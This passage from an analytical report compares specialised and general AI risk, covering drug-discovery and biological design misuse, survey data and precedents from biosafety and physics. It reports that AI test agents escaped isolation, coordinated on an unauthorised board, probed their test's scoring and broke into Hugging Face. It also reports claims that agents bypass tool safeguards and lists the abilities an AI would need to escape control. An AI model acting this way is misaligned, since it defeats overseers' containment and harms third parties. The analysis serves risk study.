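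The timeline also leaves out hacking and other intentional causes. This is a large omission because the same paper calls AI made malevolent on purpose the most dangerous type. The "moderate" rating therefore covers only accidents, and the harm in 1983 stayed within that rating in large part because of one officer.

### Drug-discovery software and toxic molecules

The best-known example of deliberate misuse is a demonstration by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that looks for drugs for rare diseases. A Swiss arms-control conference had asked it to explain how somebody might misuse its software. Its program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and normally avoids those that look toxic, but for the demonstration the researchers had it seek toxicity. In under six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed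 to Make Chemical Weapons*. The candidates included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the software scored as more toxic than VX.

The company made none of the molecules and decided not to narrow down the list. The toxicity scores came from the software, so nobody knows how many are right. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, correctly concludes that the exercise showed how easily somebody can redirect such a model, but not that its new molecules are toxic.

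Anyone who wanted a weapon would still need advanced chemistry, engineering skill, the right materials and a safe way to handle the product. Margaret Kosal of Georgia Tech makes this point in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* and adds that new chemicals are harder to work with than known ones because nobody has studied their properties. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) argue in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* that the traditional agents remain easier to make. If so, an attacker would gain little from the list.

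The researchers who ran the demonstration are more worried about access. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports their concern that many companies make molecules to order and few checks would stop a dangerous request. An attacker might then buy a molecule instead of learning how to make it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University told Scientific American that past weapons programmes repeatedly failed to do in practice what seemed possible in theory, and that regulation could be premature. Neither side can settle the disagreement with an experiment, because running one would be too dangerous.

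### Biological design tools

Biological tools could be worse, because some pathogens spread by themselves. These tools predict how proteins or genes behave, or propose new ones. RAND, an American research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading tools. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 were rated Red, for high concern, and 15 Amber, which means they need a closer look case by case. Several Red tools have functions such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

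*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that 61.5% of the 13 tools classed as potentially dangerous are fully open-source, which would be eight tools. Their developers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The review also cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The 13 came from a group of 57 that assessors chose for being state of the art, so the potentially dangerous share of that group, nearly a quarter, can't be assumed to apply to all 1,107.

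A Red rating describes what a tool could contribute and does not show that anyone could start an epidemic with it. The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) considered three harmful uses: designing toxins and other biomolecules, making an existing pathogen more virulent, and designing a virus from scratch. It found that the tools then available could not design a new virus capable of causing an epidemic, and that AI design does not replace laboratory testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* also states that someone must make and evaluate an AI-generated design before anyone can tell whether it has practical use.

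Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, describes progress up to spring 2026 as steady and incremental. The models still struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations, and laboratory work remains a significant constraint. Teran expects that within two to five years, automated cycles of design, testing and retraining may reduce the need for laboratory expertise.

A design tool can make an attack much more likely even if the laboratory work remains difficult, because an attacker has to succeed at every step and the chances multiply. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an attacker has a 20% chance of finding a workable design and a 1% chance of producing it. The chance of success is 0.2%. A perfect design tool would raise it to 1%, five times as much, even though production is as hard as before. But if the attacker could have copied a known agent, design was never much of an obstacle, so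 the tool barely changes the chance of an attack, though it might make the attack more severe.

### A trial with novices

General models might help with the steps that design tools leave out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus, using a harmless virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

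Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). In the chatbot group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, though this difference could have been chance. The chatbot group also got further through almost all the intermediate steps. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that a chatbot makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

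The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 didn't give novices the skills of a virologist, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to succeed. Because so few participants did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models it tested are also more than a year old. On the other hand, participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

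Brent and McKelvey (2025) are more pessimistic, arguing in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. But they rely on examples of the guidance that models give, and the trial suggests that good written guidance doesn't reliably produce good laboratory work. According to Teran, OpenAI and Anthropic concluded that their own April 2026 models give meaningful help to people with some technical background, but not the equivalent of an expert's help with novel catastrophic weapons.

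### General agents that operate specialised tools

Chatbots and design tools have opposite weaknesses. In the trial, chatbots often proposed the wrong genetic sequences. Specialised software is better suited to that task, but it needs an operator who knows which tool to choose, how to prepare the data and what the output means. An AI agent could be that operator. In its protein-design campaign, Claude has already successfully run other people's programs in place of a human expert, though for a benign purpose.

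*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, argues that combining agents with biological tools creates risks that neither presents to the same degree alone. The combination might let untrained people use tools that now require training, and help experts design something more harmful than they otherwise could. The evidence so far is preliminary. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents and found that they could manage the initial steps of using such tools. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* describes a similar situation in chemistry, where the need for equipment, regulated ingredients and practical skill limits the danger for now, but general models are weakening these barriers.

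Safeguards in specialised tools may not help much. The Frontier Model Forum cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable such safeguards, and warns that an agent might rebuild a restricted tool's functions from published papers. A world without general systems would therefore keep one real protection, because using the tools would still require expertise. That would not stop people who already have it, such as the staff of a state weapons programme.

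### The attack on Hugging Face

In all these cases, the danger begins with a person who wants to do harm, but in July 2026 it began with AI agents. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of a large number of agents when, between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

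METR examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

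The incident undermines the common reassurances that developers can keep agents isolated during testing and will notice quickly if the isolation fails. It was not a catastrophe, however, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it knew.

### Breadth, autonomy, skill and access

The table compares the cases by four features. The entries are judgements.

| Case | Broad abilities | Acted without a person | Skill in a dangerous field | Access to what it could harm |
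|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 false alarm | No | No | No | Only through an officer |
| 2010 market crash | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Drug-discovery software | No | No | Yes | No |
| Biological design tools | No | No | Some | No |
| Chatbots in the novice trial | Yes | No | Some | Only through novices |
| OpenAI's agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Harm occurred in the two cases where a system could act on its own and had access to something it could damage. Only one of those systems was general. Six cases chosen for their prominence can't establish a rule, but they suggest that generality is neither necessary nor sufficient for serious harm.

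Broad capabilities may still have mattered at Hugging Face. A system trained only to break into computers might have managed the intrusion, but it seems less likely to have worked out that the scoring was worth investigating, or to have organised several hundred others through written messages. Nobody has repeated the test with specialised hacking agents, so this remains a guess.

### Misuse and loss of control

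In misuse, a person does harm with a system that works as they intend. In loss of control, a system pursues something its operators don't want and they cannot stop it. The two can overlap. Bengio and colleagues note that someone might deliberately release an AI that resists being shut down, whether for profit, out of malice or because they want machines to replace humanity.

Specialised systems also pursue their scores in ways their designers did not intend. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker mention a program that paused a game to avoid losing, and another that learned to ride a bicycle in circles around its target. The Hugging Face attack was the same kind of failure. The game-playing program was harmless because it could not act outside the game.

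To escape human control permanently, an AI system would have to foresee that people will intervene, deceive them, copy itself or acquire resources, and carry out a plan over a long period. Bengio and colleagues list deception, persuasion, programming and long-term planning among the dangerous abilities. A protein-folding program has none of these, and more computing power would only make it better at folding proteins. Limiting generality therefore protects much better against loss of control than against misuse, where a person supplies the planning and deception.

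Cybersecurity is the exception. An agent built only for hacking could not sort mail or drive a car, so it would count as specialised by Yampolskiy's redesign test. But its domain includes the computers it runs on and those it might copy itself to. A limit that permitted any single-domain agent would therefore not restrict hacking, one of the abilities that matter most for keeping control of AI.

Narrowing what a system knows is also only one way to make it safer. Bengio and colleagues suggest restricting its actions, letting it plan only over a short period and having a second AI check its proposals. These measures would help even with a specialised hacking agent, which narrow knowledge does little to make safer. They can also apply to a general system, so some of the safety that people attribute to specialisation may be available without it if the restrictions hold, which they did not at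 Hugging Face.

### Specialised agents acting together

A network of specialised agents can be general as a whole, as in Drexler's proposal. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker expect a general system to have all the failures of narrow systems, plus new ones that arise when those failures combine. A network of specialised agents could have these combined failures too when its agents interact. Trading programs, for example, already react to one another's orders faster than a person can follow.

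Large numbers of agents make such interactions hard to prevent. Suppose each of 1,200 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of finding a way to communicate with the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. A laboratory that tested one agent at a time would almost always see it stay within its limits.

OpenAI's agents could coordinate because they shared a language and could understand one another's plans. A weather model and a protein model can do neither, so connecting them would not let them conspire. The danger is greater where specialised agents can exchange instructions, or where a program coordinates them. Drexler's network of services needs such a coordinator to be useful, so the more of general AI's benefits a network delivers, the less anyone can rely on the narrowness of its parts for safety.

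### The break-even risk when specialised systems are dangerous too

Let r be the probability of catastrophe in a world that keeps to specialised systems. That world is now worth (1 − r)(L + sB). Let p stand for the whole risk in a world that also builds general systems, including any danger the two worlds share. The break-even value of p is then

1 − (1 − r)(L + sB)/(L + B).

With L = 400 and B = 100, as before, it takes these values:

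| Residual risk r | Break-even risk if s = 0.5 | Break-even risk if s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 2% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.7% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 6.9% |

A residual risk of 1% raises the break-even risk at s = 0.9 from 2% to about 3%. Nearly all of the increase is the residual risk itself, so general systems can still add only about two percentage points of risk before reaching break-even. Dangerous drug-discovery software is a poor argument for building AGI, because the software would exist with or without AGI.

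The argument is stronger if general systems would reduce the shared dangers. Suppose r is 1%, all of it from biological misuse, and general systems would improve defences enough to eliminate that risk but add a 2% risk of loss of control. The total of 2% is below the break-even 3%, so building them is worthwhile. Suppose instead that they would double the risk of misuse to 2%, by operating the tools for people who otherwise couldn't, and add a 3% risk of loss of control. The total is then 4.9%, so staying with specialised systems is better. The Frontier Model Forum's concerns point towards the second case, but nobody has measured whether general systems would raise or lower the shared dangers.

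The formula also counts every catastrophe as a total loss. Loss of control to a superintelligence might be that bad, but an engineered epidemic would probably destroy only part of what exists. If r stands for the expected fraction lost, as Bostrom allows in his model, a 10% chance of losing a tenth of everything counts as 1%. Misuse then counts for less than its probability alone would suggest, unless one thinks civilisation might never recover from a partial collapse.

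## What researchers and the public say about the trade-off

Few surveys directly measure how much risk people would accept in return for AI's benefits. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, came close when it surveyed 475 people for its panel report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). About two thirds worked in academia and 19% in corporate research, a fifth were students, and just over half came from North America.

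In the survey, 77% of respondents chose designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit as the priority, while 23% chose directly pursuing AGI. Yet 70% opposed halting research until safety mechanisms exist, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% must belong to both majorities, because 77 and 70 add up to 47 more than 100. The two answers are compatible because one is about what to work on first and the other is about what to forbid. A researcher can spend her career on reliable medical software without wanting to stop a colleague from studying AGI. The halt also had a stricter condition, a guarantee of control, which allows almost no risk, while an acceptable balance allows some.

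Some people may have opposed the halt for practical reasons. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* describes the majority as either against a halt or convinced that nobody could enforce one. And 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, which would make a halt seem unnecessary. The panel's summary, quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, is that researchers favour a "cautious yet forward-moving approach".

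Anyone who thinks ChatGPT is worth its risks could have given the same answer as the 77%, so the figure doesn't show support for Yampolskiy's proposal. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI with a physical body. The answers on AGI may therefore come from far fewer than 475 people, probably those most interested in it.

### How likely researchers think catastrophe is

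AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and about 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

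Researchers estimated the probability that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Many people who worry about disaster also expect things to go well. In the 2023 round of the survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

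Researchers agree much less about what to do. AI Impacts asked them which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. In the 2024 round, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable systems. The attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents may have changed some minds, but the two surveys asked different questions of different people, so the size of any shift is unknown.

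The response rate was 10%, so the views of the people who didn't reply could change the result. If only 30% of them would put the risk at 10% or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 32%, not 51%. AI Impacts found in 2023 that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, which is reassuring, but worried people within each group may still have replied more often. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

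Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, was invited to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace notes that she has asked the question in four different ways and received similar answers. This shows that the exact phrasing matters little, but all four versions still raise the subject of extinction.

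An open-ended question avoids that problem. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with the 10% median, since a person can take a one-in-ten chance of disaster seriously and still worry more about a nearer problem. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% saw false information such as deepfakes as a substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, about 70% said the same of dangerous groups obtaining tools such as engineered viruses, and only 46% said so of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Specialised systems could contribute to several of the more common concerns, so giving up general systems would not remove them.

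### Different experts and different catastrophes

A probability of catastrophe depends on who gives it and what counts as a catastrophe, as the table shows.

| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | No limit | 10% |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 3% |
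| Forecasters with strong records, same tournament | Extinction | To 2100 | 0.4% |
| 272 specialists in AI risk, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or vast damage to democracy or privacy | To 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Audience at a public event at Harvard | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | No limit | 40–60% |

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes the panel of 272, which researchers at MIT ran in three rounds so that members could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. Its figures look alarming beside the others because it defines catastrophe much more broadly. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count. The members had also chosen to work on the subject. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 269 of the 272 had at least two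 years' experience working on AI risk, and only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company. The panel estimated that cost-effective precautions would reduce every risk but leave five above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks.

Experts may also disagree because they picture AI differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or they might have skipped the arguments because they found the subject implausible.

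None of these figures can be used directly in the break-even formula, because AI Impacts asks about all future AI, not only the risk that general systems add. Even if the median researcher's 10% were all added risk, it would only just equal the break-even risk in the earlier example at a benefit share of 0.5. At a share of 0.9, even 3% would exceed the break-even risk.

Collecting more answers doesn't make estimates of AI risk reliable. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the errors partly cancel out because everyone can see the ox, and some people guess too high while others guess too low. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and researchers who rely on the same few arguments may all be wrong in the same direction. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". In the same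 interview, quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said that nobody knows how to estimate that chance.

### When the wording moves the answer by 56 years

AI Impacts asks researchers in two ways when machines will overtake people. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2042. When the question was when people could automate every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats such gaps between differently worded questions as a general weakness of expert surveys.

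The difference matters for anyone who wants to use specialised systems first. If general systems are 70 years away, specialised AI has time to do a great deal for medicine before anyone must decide whether to build them. If they are 16 years away, a drug entering development now might only just be reaching patients by then.

### What the public expects and what it wants

The public is much less hopeful about AI than experts are. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation that takes no position on policy, asked both groups what effect AI would have on the United States over the next 20 years. In results published in 2025 and reported by Portfolio, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected a positive effect.

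In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% called it somewhat or very likely, and 63% said the same about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. But 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. "Somewhat likely" may mean 5% to one person and 60% to another, so the poll can't show what probability people had in mind or how high a probability they would accept.

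The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, polled 2,000 American adults, and 64% said that work on superhuman AI should stop until someone proves it safe, or should stop for good (SiliconANGLE (2025)). AI News' *Coalition calls for ban on superintelligent AI development amid safety fears* reports the same 64% as support for an immediate pause on advanced AI, which is a different policy. A person could oppose superhuman AI until it is proven safe and still see no need to pause anything that companies are building today. In the same poll, 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development and 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. Both options combine speed with regulation, so it's unclear which mattered more to people.

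The AI Policy Institute, which also campaigns for stronger rules, found that 83% of Americans want to regulate AI or slow it down. NDTV's September 2026 article *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that 65% want US companies to pace development even if China does not agree to. The forum user who questioned Yampolskiy in 2013 asked what would happen if some country ignored the rules, and according to this poll, most Americans would still want restraint. However, respondents give up nothing by saying so, and they might answer differently if the question mentioned lost jobs or a military disadvantage.

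The two neutral pollsters asked Americans what they expect from AI, and the answers confirm that people are worried about it. The evidence that Americans want strict limits comes from two campaigning groups, which asked people what they want and favour strict limits themselves. Their figures may still be accurate, but a neutral pollster should repeat the questions before anyone relies on the exact percentages.

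### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a limit is the Statement on Superintelligence, a petition organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, signed it. The statement names only superintelligence, although SiliconANGLE describes its target as AGI, so someone could sign it without objecting to AI that only matches human abilities. The preamble says AI tools could bring great health and prosperity, which is close to Yampolskiy's view.

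The number of signatures on a petition doesn't show how widely its view is shared, because people who disagree have nothing to sign and nobody records how many saw the petition and ignored it. A thousand signatures could come from a profession in which 5% agree or one in which 95% do. The same applies to the July 2026 letter on pacing from employees of AI companies. Unlike an anonymous survey, though, a petition can show that particular experts hold a view and will defend it in public.

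*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the Harvard audience's average risk estimate before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% in the 2023 survey of researchers that supplied the question. The organisers attribute the gap partly to who chose to attend, though they had altered the question's wording slightly and more than two years had passed since the survey.

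Surveys could help establish whether the world has met the Statement's two conditions. At the end of 2024, about half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more, which is far from a scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe.

### Asking about specialised AI

None of these questions lets people choose between specialised and general AI. A useful poll would describe both and state the drawbacks of each. It might offer specialised systems that cure most cancers in 30 years with a 1% risk of catastrophe, or general systems that do so in 15 years with a 3% risk. By giving different people different numbers, the pollster could find how much extra risk would lead half of them to choose the specialised systems. That would test Haggstrom's suspicion that most people would reject such a trade-off outright, and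 it would provide some of the evidence about consent that he finds missing from Bostrom's argument.

It would not reveal the benefit share. Suppose a typical person accepts an added risk of up to 2%. That limit fits the break-even formula with B = 100 for someone who values the existing world at L = 400 and thinks specialised systems can deliver 90% of the benefits. It also fits someone who thinks they can deliver only half but values the existing world at L = 2,400, perhaps because she counts future generations.

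Surveys are better suited to the question of who should decide. In the AAAI survey, 82% of respondents said that AGI should be under public control if private companies develop it. This is good evidence of what AI researchers want, but they have no special authority over a risk that everyone would bear. The polls of the American public better represent the people at risk, though Americans are only about 4% of the world's population.

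## How other sciences have weighed dangerous research

Biologists and physicists have also had to decide whether to run experiments that might harm people who never agreed to them. They have usually decided for themselves, and have rarely put benefits and risks on a common scale. In one case, a government paid for a formal study of whether safer research could deliver the same benefits. People need to know the same about specialised AI as an alternative to general AI.

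### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria. One planned experiment would have given *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance, new toxins or DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

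In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They sorted experiments by how dangerous they seemed and matched each level with precautions, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. They did not calculate the probability of a disaster or the value of the research. For riskier work, they also wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and they ruled out a few experiments for the time being. Like Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's timeline of AI failures, the scheme covered accidents but not misuse, because the organisers had kept biological weapons off the agenda.

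The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large public funder of medical research, issued guidelines along these lines in 1976. It relaxed them over the next few years as evidence grew that most of the work was harmless. By 1982 bacteria were producing human insulin for patients. The halt had done little harm, because it lasted only months and nobody yet had a product to sell. Scientists could also learn about the danger from small, contained experiments, and waiting is most valuable when that is possible.

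NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the agency's nearly 50-year-old guidelines. An NIH comparison (2026) shows that the current guidelines apply to research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA, while the draft would also cover toxins and natural agents that cause human disease. The current guidelines don't cover research on an unmodified deadly virus, though other rules might. The use of recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA is easy to recognise but is an imperfect guide to danger, and the generality of an AI system may be an imperfect guide too.

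### Whether safer virus research could do the same job

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. It became controversial in 2011, when two teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed roughly 60% of the people known to have caught it but did not spread easily from person to person, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Supporters said the experiments would show which mutations to watch for and help with vaccines. Critics feared that an accident or misuse could start the kind of pandemic the research was meant to prevent.

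In October 2014, the US government paused funding for such work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. One NIH institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about affected projects. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, for advice. To inform the panel, NIH gave the consultancy Gryphon Scientific a $1.1 million contract to assess the work's risks and benefits, as reported in CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*.

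In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016), Gryphon estimated how much more dangerous modified viruses were than natural ones. It also compared the benefits of gain-of-function experiments with those of other research that might serve the same purpose. For AI, the equivalent is to ask what share of the benefits could come from specialised systems, which correspond to the safer experiments.

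But the two comparisons did not have to use the same alternative. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that computer modelling carries no risk of a pandemic, work on natural viruses carries a risk of 3 units, and work on modified viruses a risk of 5. Modified viruses then add 2 units of risk if the alternative is natural viruses, but 5 if modelling could replace the experiments. A consistent assessment of general AI would compare both its benefits and its risks with those of the specialised systems that would take its place.

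The assessment put numbers on the risk of accidents but described benefits largely in words and gave them no probabilities, as Casagrande, Meyer and Berger (2015) explained in an earlier progress update of the same name. Readers therefore cannot subtract the expected deaths from the benefits to get a net figure.

How easily safer methods can replace the experiments depends on their purpose. Vaccine manufacturers need flu strains that grow quickly, and selecting for faster growth is itself a gain of function, so a safer method has to avoid growing the virus. Researchers have adapted the SARS virus to mice to test treatments, because ordinary mice barely fall ill, but they can also breed mice with the human protein that the virus attaches to. The assessment found serious weaknesses in the experiments meant to help predict pandemics. Biosafety Now's *New USG DURC policy*, from a group that campaigns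 against risky virus research, quotes the assessment's finding that several uncertainties "significantly compromise the predictive value of molecular markers" for a virus's ability to spread and cause disease. This finding undercuts much of the experiments' claimed benefit, because spotting dangerous mutations in nature was one of the main reasons given for doing them.

The Congressional Research Service reports that critics of gain-of-function research propose alternatives such as vaccines that work against all strains, new antiviral drugs and faster vaccine production. Such a vaccine would make it less important to know which mutations let bird flu spread between people, though it would not identify them. So safer research may deliver the same protection without producing the same knowledge. Similarly, patients can benefit from a cancer drug found by a specialised program, even though the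 program does not learn everything a general AI scientist might have learned while finding it.

In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026) complains that the assessment came after the controversy had begun and dealt mainly with risks, and that nobody weighed those risks against the supposed benefits. Lynn Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, covered only the chapter on accidents because he had less than a month to comment on a thousand pages. Some researchers doubt that any such assessment can settle the matter, because laboratories report accidents to different bodies or to nobody. Others answer that people in many fields assess risks with incomplete data. Both are partly right, because poor data prevent a precise total, but the finding about mutations was useful without one.

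In 2017, the US health department adopted a rule that it could fund work expected to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen only if no feasible, equally effective and safer method could address the same scientific question. This wording favoured the experiments, since a universal vaccine would not address the same question even if it saved as many lives. According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), the review panel saw only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them.

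A panel can review only the studies that are referred to it. In one NIH-funded study, researchers inserted spike proteins from eight coronaviruses into a bat virus called WIV1, and the result could infect human cells. NIH reportedly decided that neither the pause nor the 2017 rules applied to this work. Some observers think both should have. Others say the work enhanced nothing, because the original virus could also infect human cells.

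### From review to prohibition

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, sets the current rules. It ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This is work that carries a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making an organism more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The rules do not restrict most purely computational research, including the use of biological design tools.

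Scientists must state in writing whether their project might qualify. If it might, a single independent body reviews it, and the funding agency can support it only if it falls outside the prohibited class. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding.

This largely removes the question of alternatives, because scientists must change a prohibited experiment even if they can prove that nothing else would work. Yet a footnote calls for weighing a contribution to new medicines against the possible harm, so benefits still affect what the definition covers. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis,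 which spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects on hold until the agency had its own rules for applying the policy. A definition based on outcomes can cover dangers missing from any list, but it also covers work that is only modestly dangerous.

### Particle colliders and very small numbers

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began running at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in 2000, some people worried that it might destroy the Earth. One scenario involved "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. Brookhaven asked four physicists to review such scenarios. Their main evidence of safety was that cosmic rays, which are natural particles, have struck the Moon and other bodies at very high energies for billions of years without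 destroying them. Brookhaven went ahead with RHIC, and CERN, the European physics laboratory, later went ahead with its Large Hadron Collider.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent objected that the published limits on the risk were not small given what was at stake. One limit was about 1 in 50 million over ten years. With six billion people alive, a risk of that size would mean 120 deaths on average, and a laboratory that expected to kill 120 members of the public would not get permission. The figure was an upper limit and the true risk may well be zero, but the calculation had not ruled out a risk as high as 1 in 50 million. Kent added that physicists and administrators had chosen the standard of safety without involving professional risk managers or representatives of the public.

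*Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) describes a related worry raised by Richard Posner, an American judge. He doubted that the four reviewers were disinterested, since they had strong reasons to want the experiments to happen. He proposed a federal board with the power to forbid research in fields such as high-energy physics and nanotechnology if it created an undue risk to human survival. Disinterested reviewers would be hard to find, because almost anyone able to check the physics is a physicist. But a board could at least have physicists estimate the risk and other people decide how much risk to accept.

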